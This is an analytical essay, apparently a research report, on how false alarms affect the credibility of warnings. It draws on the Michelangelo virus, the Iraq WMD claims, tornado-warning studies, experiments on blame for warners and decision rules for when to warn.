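| Precision | Exact date and effect, but a hundredfold range in the number of victims | No date and no agreed test of what counts | Weapons that supposedly already existed |
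| Error admitted | By some editors, but not by McAfee | No clear error to admit | By an official commission and later by the head of US intelligence |
| Later warnings | Some sceptical press, but businesses kept buying protection | No clear sign of lower belief | Some allied officials reportedly doubted the warning about Ukraine |

All three groups that gave warnings had something to gain, so self-interest alone cannot explain why only the Iraq claims seem to have affected how people received a later warning. Self-interest did give critics an explanation when a forecast failed. Reporters who had repeated McAfee's figure for Michelangelo without mentioning his business were drawing attention to that business by the evening of 6 March.

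Precision probably matters more. Everyone could see within a day that the Michelangelo forecasts were wrong, and the occupation of Iraq showed almost as clearly that the claims about its weapons were false. Warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor gave no date, so nobody has been able to show that they were wrong. A vague warning therefore protects the warner's reputation but also makes it harder to improve. The United States got credit for its warning about Ukraine because it had said what would happen and roughly when.

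The warnings differed most in what people did because of them. After the Michelangelo warning, people spent some money and an afternoon checking disks. The Iraq warning led to a war that, according to The Colorado Sun, killed about 4,500 US troops and cost the United States an estimated $2 trillion, including the later campaign against Islamic State. Far more Iraqis died. Even after that false alarm, Britain was willing to believe the next American warning, and France and Germany had several other reasons to doubt it. A mistaken post about phone chargers is therefore unlikely to do much damage by itself.

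Admitting the error did not obviously help credibility. The WMD Commission, which Bush appointed, called the work on Iraq "a major intelligence failure" in 2005 and criticised both the agencies' findings and how they had communicated them. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said in 2023 that the agencies had since adopted common standards for analysis. Allies were still bringing up Iraq 17 years after the commission reported, whereas McAfee, who admitted no error, took his company public within months. But governments seldom appoint a commission over a small mistake, so the warners who admit the most will tend to be those who made the worst mistakes.

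## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Weather agencies issue warnings so often that researchers can compare people who have had many false alarms with people who have had few, which nobody can do with Y2K or the claims about Iraq. Most early studies found that false alarms made little difference to how people responded to the next warning. Several later studies found a cry-wolf effect, but a larger survey then did not.

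### Hurricanes and a failed earthquake prediction

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published his laboratory experiments on the cry-wolf effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Trainor and colleagues cite the book for a belief common in weather safety work, that people who are warned too often become complacent and stop taking cover.

Field researchers have mostly not found that false alarms make people ignore the next warning. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied responses to repeated hurricane evacuation orders and found that false alarms did not significantly affect the decision to leave. Other researchers reached similar conclusions about floods, wildfires and tornadoes.

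Atwood and Major (1998) studied a failed earthquake prediction. Theirs is the early study closest to a warning about an undocumented threat, because the public had no long run of earlier predictions to judge this one by. Trainor and colleagues list it among the papers that found false alarms had little effect on how people regard later warnings. But the study covers only one failed prediction, so it cannot show the effect of repeated false alarms like those in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

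Much of the research on warnings also relies on what people say they would do in an imagined emergency, or on their memories of events from long ago. Someone may sincerely tell an interviewer that they would go down to the basement, but stay where they are when a real warning comes.

### More deaths where more warnings are false

Economists avoided this problem by counting casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. If the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. Trainor and colleagues give a range of 29% to 40% for casualties, which they attribute to a 2006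 paper by the same economists.

These effects are large, and they held when Simmons and Sutter allowed for other differences between tornadoes. But casualty figures do not show how the victims responded to warnings. The tornadoes that are hardest to predict may also be the hardest to escape, so an area could have both a high false alarm ratio and a high death toll even if nobody ignored a warning.

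Many people blamed false alarms for the deaths in the 2011 tornado season, and false alarms may well have contributed, but a near-normal false alarm ratio cannot explain why that year was so much worse than others. Almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, compared with about 75% nationally. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes James Spann, a television meteorologist in Birmingham, as having "no doubt" that a high false alarm ratio killed people that year. It also reports that the National Weather Service partly blamed false alarms for the deaths in Joplin, Missouri, where one tornado killed 158 people despite timely and accurate warnings.

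### Two surveys that disagree

Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done after a recent warning. Their published coefficients imply that if a county's official false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any precaution were about 18% lower. For example, if 60% of residents acted in one county, about 55% would act in a similar county with the higher ratio. The odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

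Residents badly misjudged the ratio, and their estimates of it did not predict what they had done, so it is unclear how they could have responded to it.

People may learn from false alarms without keeping count of them. Someone who has gone down to the basement for five false alarms may wait a little longer at the sixth warning, yet still tell an interviewer that false alarms are rare. People are especially likely to say so just after a real tornado, and 14 of the 17 events the researchers studied included one.

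The pattern may also have little to do with false alarms. Each county had only one official ratio, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different ratios. The counties ranged from the Bronx to rural Mississippi, and the events ranged from storms with no tornado to tornadoes with the second-highest strength rating. The researchers controlled for how many tornadoes a county usually had, but not for how dangerous the latest storm was. If the counties with high ratios had weaker storms, their residents had less reason to shelter.

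Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), tested the same idea with four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, but the true average for their counties was about 88%. As in the earlier study, people's guesses were unrelated to the official ratio, but this time the ratio did not predict whether they had acted on a warning.

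The two pairs of surveys are unlikely to have missed a real effect because they were too small or imprecise. Trainor and colleagues found that the odds fell by 18% for every ten-point rise in the ratio, but the margins of error allow for a fall of at most about 3% in the first pair of surveys and about 6% in the second.

Each study has a weakness that the other lacks. Lim and colleagues asked people to recall a tornado that may have happened years earlier, whereas Trainor and colleagues interviewed everyone within a month. But Lim and colleagues drew on counties across twelve states, so a few unusual counties could less easily have distorted their result. The true effect is probably much smaller than 18%, at least in the Southeast.

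### What people say about false alarms

Surveys of perceived false alarm rates give even less consistent results. In a study of Nebraska undergraduates, those who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter. Lim and colleagues found the opposite. One explanation is that people who act on every warning are the most likely to notice when nothing follows, whereas people who ignore warnings have no reason to remember them.

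*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a study of heavy rain in Japan, used a survey of 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture, where officials had issued a warning for Tropical Storm Yun-yeung in 2023. To try to remove the differences between people, the researchers compared residents who had already thought false alarms were common with otherwise similar residents who had not. They found no significant difference in any type of protective action, and no sign that some kinds of people reacted more strongly than others. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and the study measured only people's impressions of how common false alarms were. The American surveys found that such impressions are almost unrelated to the official ratio, so the Japanese result does not show that false alarms themselves are harmless.

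Lim and colleagues also asked people why they had not acted on a warning. The most common answer, from 1,341 people, was that they had not believed the storm was a threat. Another 868 said that previous experience had suggested they were not in danger, and 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. Those who cited previous experience could include people who had learned from false alarms to stay put, so the survey does not rule out a cry-wolf effect. But it was fairly uncommon for people to say that they disbelieved the alert itself.

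Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no significant change in anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings. These answers describe intentions, which are weaker evidence than actual behavior.

Lim and colleagues conclude that forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a tornado warning should issue it. Their results support this for the Southeast, where most warnings are already false alarms and a few more would hardly change people's experience. There is less evidence that the advice holds for an agency that seldom warns.

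### The road-salting experiment

LeClerc and Joslyn could assign false alarms to people at random, which none of these surveys could do. The details are in LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Students played the manager of a company that had to keep a town's roads free of ice for 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and the company paid a $5,000 penalty if the manager did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

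Besides a temperature forecast, most participants received advice from a computer aid, which the researchers had set to recommend salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Lower settings produced more false alarms but missed fewer freezes. Half of the people with an aid also saw the probability of freezing. Participants could win small cash prizes for good results. The researchers excluded those who seemed not to be taking the task seriously, which left 354 participants.

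The temperature reached freezing on 18 nights in every group. The last two columns compare how often participants followed the advice with how often a group without the aid made the same choice. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

| Aid advised salting at | Nights advised | False alarms | Missed freezes | False alarm ratio | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
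|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Across both formats, participants whose aid gave 68% false alarms followed its advice significantly less than those whose aid gave 64%, with average scores of 1.05 and 1.16. LeClerc and Joslyn describe this as the first significant cry-wolf effect they know of from a controlled experiment on weather decisions, in PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). They call the effect moderate and describe false alarms as "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

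Reducing false alarms below the normal level did not help. Among people who saw only the advice, those who got 60% false alarms followed it no more than those who got 64%, and they did not make significantly better decisions.

Stating the probability worked better. At the 20% setting, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991. Someone who followed the advice every night would have averaged $920, so stating it removed almost half of the avoidable cost. Trust ratings also rose, from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

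The experiment is good evidence that false alarms can change behaviour, but it does not prove that participants lost trust unfairly. The 10% setting produced eleven more warnings than the 20% setting, and these caught two freezes. Following all eleven cost $11,000 and saved $10,000 in penalties, so a participant who had grown sceptical of such an aid was roughly correct. The experiment also covered a narrow range of false-alarm rates, because more than half of the warnings were false in every group. The results therefore cannot show how people would treat a source that was usually right or never right.

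Other experiments give some support for stating a probability. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which adding probabilities to a standard warning map increased people's trust and their understanding of how likely a tornado was. But in earlier versions of the salting task, LeClerc found that people who saw a probability of roughly 17% to 23% salted less often than people who saw only a temperature, even though salting was worthwhile. Stating a low probability may make a warning more honest but also easier to ignore. This matters for undocumented threats because many of them are unlikely to do harm.

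### Missed events also cost trust

An agency that warns less often has fewer false alarms but misses more events. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that both kinds of error lowered public trust in the National Weather Service, and linked lower trust to a weaker intention to respond to future tornado warnings. They asked about hypothetical responses, so the study is better evidence about trust than about action.

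The salting experiment may show the same problem. The aid set at 40% had the fewest false alarms, and its users rated their trust in the forecasts slightly higher than any other group did. Yet their decisions matched its advice no more often than if they had never seen it. LeClerc suspects that the eleven missed freezes put them off. They may also have noticed that salting often paid on nights when the aid advised against it. This aid would have ranked first in a survey of trust, although following it would have cost more than following any of the others.

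According to Lim and colleagues, a smaller share of American tornado warnings have been false alarms since about 2012, but forecasters have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given shorter notice. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting shorter warning times to reduce false alarms, or the reverse.

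The balance may be different for volcanoes, because a missed eruption can be so deadly. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*) applied a forecasting model to past data from Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014. They estimate that acting on the model's forecasts could have cut the losses by about 90%, but with 40 false alarms.

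That estimate assumes that people would still have obeyed the alert that mattered. If each false alarm had led 2% of the hikers who still obeyed alerts to stop, only about 45% would have obeyed the next alert after 40 false alarms. The 2% is invented for illustration, but a cry-wolf effect too small for most surveys to detect could matter to an agency that warns often. Ardid and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend more cautious warnings only if officials can maintain compliance and trust.

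### How far weather resembles an undocumented threat

If these studies are a guide, a trusted agency can probably give one or two false alarms without losing much credibility. It is less clear whether the studies apply to warnings about rigged phone chargers or the misuse of AI.

About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, and even people who have never seen a tornado have seen the wreckage on television, so they know the threat is real even when a forecast is wrong. An undocumented threat has produced no such evidence. The nearest comparison is the roughly 30% of respondents in Lim and colleagues' survey who lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. If people stopped believing warnings because none had come true locally, the survey should have shown it, but there was no sign that higher false-alarm ratios reduced action. This is mildly reassuring, but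 those residents knew that tornadoes had struck other places.

People also usually find out within the hour whether a tornado has come, but someone who avoids a public charger never learns whether it was rigged. The weather studies measured how people respond when they can see that a warning was wrong, so they provide little evidence about warnings that nobody can check.

A false alarm may also do more damage if people already suspect the warner's motives. The National Weather Service gains little from frightening people, unlike the antivirus companies that warned about Michelangelo.

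Even weather warnings can come from officials whom people distrust. In 2026 officials in Wellington, New Zealand, evacuated hundreds of people before a storm swell that did limited damage, and critics asked whether the warning had been an overreaction. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, connect the reaction to wider distrust of government. A few weeks earlier, a mayor had refused to declare an emergency before a cyclone and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and his colleagues think "institutional trust fatigue" describes the problem better than warning fatigue, and they recommend public reviews after each event to explain why officials acted. They offer no measurements, but if they are right, researchers can't predict how people will treat an agency's next warning from its false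 alarms alone. They also need to know what people thought of the agency beforehand.

The biggest gap is that the field studies tested only whether false alarms about one hazard affect how people respond to later warnings about that same hazard. They did not test whether a false tornado warning makes people doubt a flood warning, let alone whether people doubt warnings about AI because the Y2K bug did little harm. Researchers could test the tornado and flood case fairly easily, because many American counties receive both kinds of warning from the same office.

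## How are people judged when they warn and nothing happens?

The National Weather Service can follow a false alarm with a correct warning within days, but an expert who warns of a new virus may be known to the public for that one warning and will probably have no second chance to be right. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants and concludes that people hold back from warning about unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. Most of the studies measured what warners fear, and only two measured how audiences judge them.

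This is a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and it does not seem to have been published in a journal. Caviola's list of publications gives no journal for it, and Lewis (2025), a co-author, left it out of a CV.

### The surgeon and the 8% risk

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the classic experiments on outcome bias in 1988, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead, and the man either recovered or died, depending on the version. Participants rated the physician's thinking as better when the man recovered, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. The same pattern appeared with gambles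 for money. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings said no, but outcomes affected them anyway.

Baron and Hershey suggested that knowing an outcome brings to mind the arguments on one side of a decision. After a death, for example, people think of the 8% risk. If the warning was about a virus that never came, they presumably think of the money spent on vaccines.

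The bias hurts warners far more often than surgeons. Surgeons are judged too harshly in the 8% of operations that end in death, while someone who correctly warns of a 5% risk will look wrong 95% of the time.

### What people expect if they warn

In the first of the ten studies, participants imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, which would prevent all the harm if the virus came and be wasted otherwise. If the virus killed two million, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each, so the case for warning was strong. Half the participants learned that their names would be public, and half that they would stay anonymous.

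Other studies compared an unlikely disaster with a smaller but likely one. In one study, some participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and the rest imagined one with a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected death toll was about a million either way. They said how willing they would be to pay a quarter of a month's income to give the warning anonymously. Elected local officials in the United States imagined writing a newspaper article about either a 1% chance of losing $100 million in revenue or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. AI researchers who had published at leading conferences considered two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely and severe, the other likely and moderate.

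| Participants | What they rated | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 397 US adults | Willingness to warn of the virus (1 to 7) | 4.56 in public, 5.25 anonymously |
| The same | Concern about blame | 4.12 in public, 2.90 anonymously |
| 539 US adults | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 for the unlikely storm, 3.24 for the likely one |
| The same | Fear of blame | 4.39 for the unlikely storm, 3.65 for the likely one |
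| 498 elected officials | Whether to sign the article (1 to 5) | 3.87 for the unlikely loss, 4.14 for the likely one |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 for the unlikely risk, 2.96 for the likely one |

The results are all in the same direction, and each is very unlikely to be due to chance. But they show reluctance rather than refusal, since even people who had to warn in public scored above the middle of the scale. The officials favoured anonymity more for the unlikely loss, so a higher score must mean a stronger preference for signing, and both groups leaned towards signing.

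The comparisons between risks are also hard to interpret because the unlikely disaster was always the bigger one. Participants may have feared ridicule because they were talking about 100 million deaths, rather than because the chance was only 1%. A study could separate the two by comparing a 1% and a 99% chance of the same storm, but then the 99% warning would matter far more.

The main limit of this evidence is that nearly all the participants were responding to imagined situations. The AI researchers came closest to a real decision, because they rated warnings they could give themselves. Workplace interviews confirm that the fear of speaking up exists outside experiments. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* found that a third of the cancer-ward staff interviewed feared that raising a safety concern would have negative consequences, such as being labelled "difficult". In *‘If You Don't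 Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, a junior doctor with a year of training left described deciding to say nothing until the training ended. A business forecaster quoted in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) thought that being honest about uncertainty could get a person fired. These people mostly dealt with familiar hazards, though, so the interviews can't show that fear is greater when the danger is unlikely.

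### Whether audiences really do blame them

In Study 8 by Caviola and colleagues, judges and lawyers considered a decision to warn about a risk less justifiable if the risk had not occurred than if it had. The result is more troubling in this group because courts often have to decide whether someone acted reasonably on what they knew at the time.

In Study 9, participants read about a warning of something that then did not happen. They considered the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warner had said how likely the risk was and made clear that it was unlikely but worth addressing. Letting people know in advance that an expert might later look wrong also helped when health advice changed during the pandemic. In *Brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* (2021), briefly telling people to expect changes overcame the harm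 that the changes would otherwise have done.

Warners are right to expect some blame, but they may expect too much. *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence* (Clark, Graso and colleagues, 2023) asked American adults to predict how other people would react to controversial research findings. Participants overestimated support for harmful reactions and underestimated support for helpful ones, even when the five most accurate could win $100 gift cards. The study did not cover failed warnings, but researchers could easily test whether people make a similar error there by asking one group to predict how a second group will rate a warner when nothing happens.

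### When a non-event is fair evidence against the warner

It is clearly a mistake to rate Baron and Hershey's surgeon lower because the patient died, since everyone knew the risk was 8% and the death didn't change that. But the audience for a public warning usually can't inspect the expert's reasons, so the outcome is some of the only evidence it will ever get about whether the expert has good judgement.

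How much a failed warning counts against the warner depends on how often a careful warner's warnings should come true. Suppose people think a new warner is equally likely to be careful or an alarmist, and that only 1% of an alarmist's warnings come true. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the warner is careful after several warnings about separate threats, none of which appear.

| Share of a careful warner's warnings that come true | After one non-event | After ten non-events |
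|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 40% |
| 30% | 41% | 3% |
| 90% | 9% | Almost zero |

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, urges people not to "over-update" when an unlikely catastrophe fails to happen. The first row supports this. One non-event should barely affect the reputation of someone who said 5% but badly damage that of someone who said 90%. If the warner gave no figure, listeners must guess which row applies, and many will take a dramatic warning to mean the event is likely. That would explain the result of Study 9 without assuming anyone was irrational.

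The first row also helps alarmists. A person who attaches "5%" to every fear could be wrong 50 times in a row before the chance of their being careful fell to about 10%. Low probabilities are a fair defence only if someone records the forecasts and eventually scores them.

When the audience can check the evidence for a warning, the outcome matters less to how the person who gave it is judged. In Study 7, participants were more willing to warn if there was objective evidence of the danger, such as an asteroid that anyone could see in the sky. If the asteroid misses, people have little reason to doubt the astronomer. Evidence for undocumented threats is seldom so clear, and the public can't check a warning based on secret intelligence.

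How biased the judges and lawyers in Study 8 were therefore depends on whether they accepted the expert's estimate. If they did, the outcome should not have affected their judgment of whether the warning was justified. If they suspected that the expert had misjudged the odds, some of its effect was reasonable.

Reasonable audiences can still give experts bad incentives. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of economic models, describes one by Prendergast and Stole in which people infer an expert's ability from a series of messages. Early on, more able experts change their minds more often, because they learn faster. Later, an expert stops responding to new information, because changing course would suggest the earlier messages were wrong. An expert in that position would keep giving a warning after the evidence for it had weakened.

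### Too few warnings or too many

Fear of blame is likely to keep people silent about the risks where a warning could do the most good. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) points out that dangers from new technology are likely to be rare and hard to study, so anyone who raises them has to speculate. Scientists may then disapprove of that person both for predicting doom and for holding unconventional views. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites an argument that climate scientists understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and raises the same concern about AI researchers.

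People whose warnings avert a threat may never get credit for it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) considers physicists who privately doubted that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was safe. If they objected, they would have risked their careers for nothing if nobody listened, and nobody could ever have proved them right if the experiment was stopped. The article infers from these incentives that physicists would fear speaking up, but it names none who stayed silent for that reason, and there was no indication that the collider was dangerous. Still, the reasoning applies to anyone who warns of a threat that is then averted.

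Research on forecasting describes the opposite problem. The public often checks forecasts only after a disaster, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that this makes "always predicting calamity" a worthwhile strategy. Suppose a financial crisis occurs in two years out of twenty. An honest forecaster gives a 10% chance every year, and an alarmist gives 90%. One common measure of error is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a crisis as 1 and no crisis as 0.

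| Years that people check | Honest forecaster's average error | Alarmist's average error |
|---|---|---|
| The two crisis years | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| All twenty years | 0.09 | 0.73 |

A forecaster who exaggerates threats looks brilliant to anyone who checks only the forecasts made before crises. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that exaggerating is safe for the forecaster as long as nobody evaluates the forecasts for years without a crisis.

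Whether people warn too little or too much therefore depends on which mistakes others will notice. The storm in the second study was due within three months, so everyone would know if it did not come. A warning with no date, like those of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", never reaches a day when people can say it was wrong. It also matters whether others will notice a failure to act or speak up. Y2K managers overspent because everyone would have known whom to blame for a failed computer. But an expert who keeps quiet about a danger can't be blamed if nobody else knew the expert had seen it.

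### The first person to speak

Participants in Caviola and colleagues' Study 5 were much more willing to warn about an unlikely disaster if others had already done so, because they would share any blame rather than bear it alone. In Study 6, a simulation, experts disagreed about how likely the risk was. Those who thought it very likely warned first, which made it safer for the rest to warn too.

Whether experts warn about a danger can depend on one person. Suppose ten experts all think a danger deserves a warning. The first will speak regardless, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the first is away, nobody speaks, and it looks to the public as if the field has no concerns. Letters with many signatories may work because nobody has to go first.

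Being the first to warn is not enough reason to be believed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* is about situations in which any member of a group can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery that the others want to keep secret. The person who acts tends to be the one whose judgement is furthest from everyone else's. The same can happen with warnings. Suppose 20 experts study a harmless technology, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to warn about it. The chance of at least one warning is 64%. If a real danger would almost certainly have produced a warning too, hearing one raises the probability of danger only from 50% to about 61%.

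Later warnings add less evidence than they seem to if the people giving them are only repeating earlier ones. Kuran and Sunstein (2007), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a belief about a risk can spread because people hear it often, take others' apparent belief as evidence, and keep their doubts to themselves to avoid disapproval. The agencies that copied one another's charger warnings produced a small cascade of this kind. Fear for their reputations can therefore stop people from voicing a true warning at first and from disputing a false one later.

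### Anonymous warnings

Caviola and colleagues recommend that institutions let experts warn anonymously. The institution would publish the warner's estimate, arguments, evidence and expertise, and perhaps the type of employer, but not the name. The virus study found that people were more willing to warn anonymously. However, the researchers had assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, so the study didn't test whether anonymity makes a warning less credible.

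Anonymity protects careless warners as well as careful ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten experts have good evidence of a danger and ten have only a vague worry. If they must give their names, four of the first group and one of the second speak up, so 80% of warnings are well founded. If they can stay anonymous, eight and six speak up. Twice as many good warnings get through, but only 57% of all warnings are well founded, so officials should trust each one less. Anonymity could still be worthwhile if somebody competent screens the warnings.

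Anonymous warnings are easier to screen when someone can check them directly. Medicine regulators in Tanzania, interviewed for *Monitoring, reporting and regulating medicine quality*, receive anonymous tip-offs from people they call "well-wishers". An inspector can visit the shop and look at the pills, so it hardly matters who sent the tip. An inspector can't do the same for an undocumented threat unless the warning comes with a demonstration that others can repeat. The Tanzanian informants also risked exposure when regulators needed their help with an investigation. In a research field with 30 specialists, a description of the warner's expertise might identify them.

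*Online Masquerade* discusses another benefit of anonymity, that readers judge the work without prejudice about its author, and proposes pseudonyms as a compromise. A permanent pseudonym would suit warnings well, because the audience could count how often the source had been right and the source's career would still be safe.

Another option is for experts to sign their warnings while their leanings are kept secret. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel of experts who each submit a signed, sealed judgement on whether a risk is real. Each expert has a leaning that an auditor can verify, such as funding from the industry concerned. After the experts report, the auditor can publish each expert's leaning, keep them all secret, or publish only how many experts lean each way.

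If experts report in the same way, publishing only the totals of their leanings provably gives the public as much information about the risk as publishing the full list. But the full list changes the experts' incentives. If everyone knows that an expert takes industry money, people excuse a report that favours the industry as predictable, so the expert loses little reputation by filing it. In a large panel whose members nearly always follow their leanings, the reputational reward for reporting contrary evidence is four times as large when leanings are secret, and five times as large when only totals are published, as it is with a full list.

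The main results assume that the truth eventually becomes known, which may never happen with an undocumented threat. Releasing totals also has no advantage over secrecy in a panel of one, so the scheme could make a committee more candid but would not help a lone warner.

### Asking everyone regularly

The paper's other main proposal is that institutions should regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, however speculative, with an estimate and a recommended response. An expert who answers a routine question is not raising an alarm and should attract less blame. None of the ten studies tested this proposal, but it has advantages over anonymity.

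If an institution regularly surveyed all the experts, no one would have to warn first, because everyone would answer at once. The survey would also show how many experts share a concern. In the example of the 20 experts, a harmless technology would worry one of them on average. If all 20 were asked and 12 were worried, the institution would have far better evidence than one volunteer could provide. The surveys would also keep a record of the quiet years, so an alarmist could no longer succeed by being remembered only for the crises.

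*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such estimates are speculation made to look rigorous by "pseudo-quantification". The same objection applies to many undocumented threats. Experts given a form that asks for a probability will enter one whether or not they have a basis for it, and an average of 20 guesses can look like a measurement. It would help to ask them for reasons as well as numbers, and to let them answer that they don't know.

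Such a list would also tend to grow, as Herley argues security advice does, and asking for speculative risks every year could make it grow much faster. Each time, the institution would have to ask its experts which of last year's risks they now think less likely, and reassure them that saying so will not count as admitting a mistake.

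## When is a warning worth its possible cost in credibility?

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when to warn, which Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run to the hillside each lose an hour's work, which costs $60 at $10 an hour. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in all. If p is the probability of a wolf, the boy should shout whenever:

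p × avoidable loss > cost of responding

The boy should therefore shout if he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%. If he followed this rule, he could be wrong up to nine times in ten, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

### Up to 99 false alarms for each wolf

On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that if a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. She thinks people who see real dangers keep quiet because they assume they will get only one chance to raise the alarm.

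Ninety-nine false alarms for every real attack is the maximum. The boy would reach it only if every warning barely cleared the 1% threshold, and then his warnings would save the village nothing, because a hundred responses cost as much as one attack.

One reply to Grace is that false alarms also burden the neighbours, who may have less to lose from a wolf. An attack might be only ten times as bad for them as a wasted trip. Suppose a wolf comes on 1% of nights, and the boy raises the alarm for 90% of wolves and on 10% of the nights without one. Over 10,000 nights, he shouts for 90 of the 100 wolves and on 990 of the 9,900 safe nights, so about 8% of his 1,080 alarms are real. That is enough for the shepherd, who should get up for any chance above 1%, but not for the neighbours, who should get up only if the chance is above 10%.

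The neighbours may ignore the boy even though they trust him completely and know exactly how good his eyesight is. Researchers therefore can't assume that people who ignore a warning have lost trust because of earlier false alarms. An apology for those alarms would not bring these neighbours back, but slightly better evidence would. If the boy raised the alarm on 8% of safe nights instead of 10%, just over 10% of his alarms would be real and the neighbours should come.

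He could also say how good his evidence is. In this invented example, he divides the same 1,080 alarms by what he noticed.

| What the boy noticed | Alarms | Wolves | Chance of a wolf | Who should come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grey shape | 180 | 60 | 33% | Shepherd and neighbours |
| A rustle | 900 | 30 | 3% | Shepherd only |

The neighbours now turn out for 60 wolves instead of none, although the boy is no better at spotting them. Roulston and Smith therefore recommend stating probabilities. A forecaster who says only "act" or "don't act" has to guess how much each listener stands to lose and how many false alarms each will tolerate.

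Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested the idea on students who played 100 rounds of a game for money. In each round a player could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. In one version protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. Players who saw the probability bought protection in 88% of the rounds when it was worth buying, compared with 62% for players who received only a recommendation. False alarms made both groups less likely to follow the next alarm, but the effect was larger for those who saw only recommendations. Explaining how the recommendation was calculated did not substitute for giving the probability. However, the loss occurred in half of all rounds on average, so the game is weak evidence about dangers with a 1% or 5% chance. LeClerc's finding that low probabilities can discourage people from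 acting is more relevant to those dangers.

A comment on *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* distinguishes a boy who means that there is a 5% chance of a wolf every evening from one who raises the alarm whenever he thinks there is at least a 5% chance that a wolf is there now. Villagers who panic at the first kind of warning have misunderstood it, since an everyday risk calls for a fence. Most undocumented threats are standing risks of this first kind. Nobody claimed that a particular airport charger was rigged, so the sensible response was an easy, lasting precaution, if any. Another commenter suggests copying counter-terrorism officials, who agree in advance on alert levels and a proportionate response to each. That makes responding to weak evidence less burdensome, and so lowers the probability at which a warning is worth giving.

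### Adding credibility to the rule

The rule so far treats each warning as the last one the warner will ever give. To include later warnings, let q be the share of people who respond now, and d the fall in that share after a false alarm. Let V be the net benefit that later warnings would bring if everyone responded to them. The warner should then speak if:

q × (p × avoidable loss − cost of responding) > (1 − p) × d × V

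A warning is worth issuing when what it can be expected to save exceeds the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the damage a false alarm would do to later warnings.

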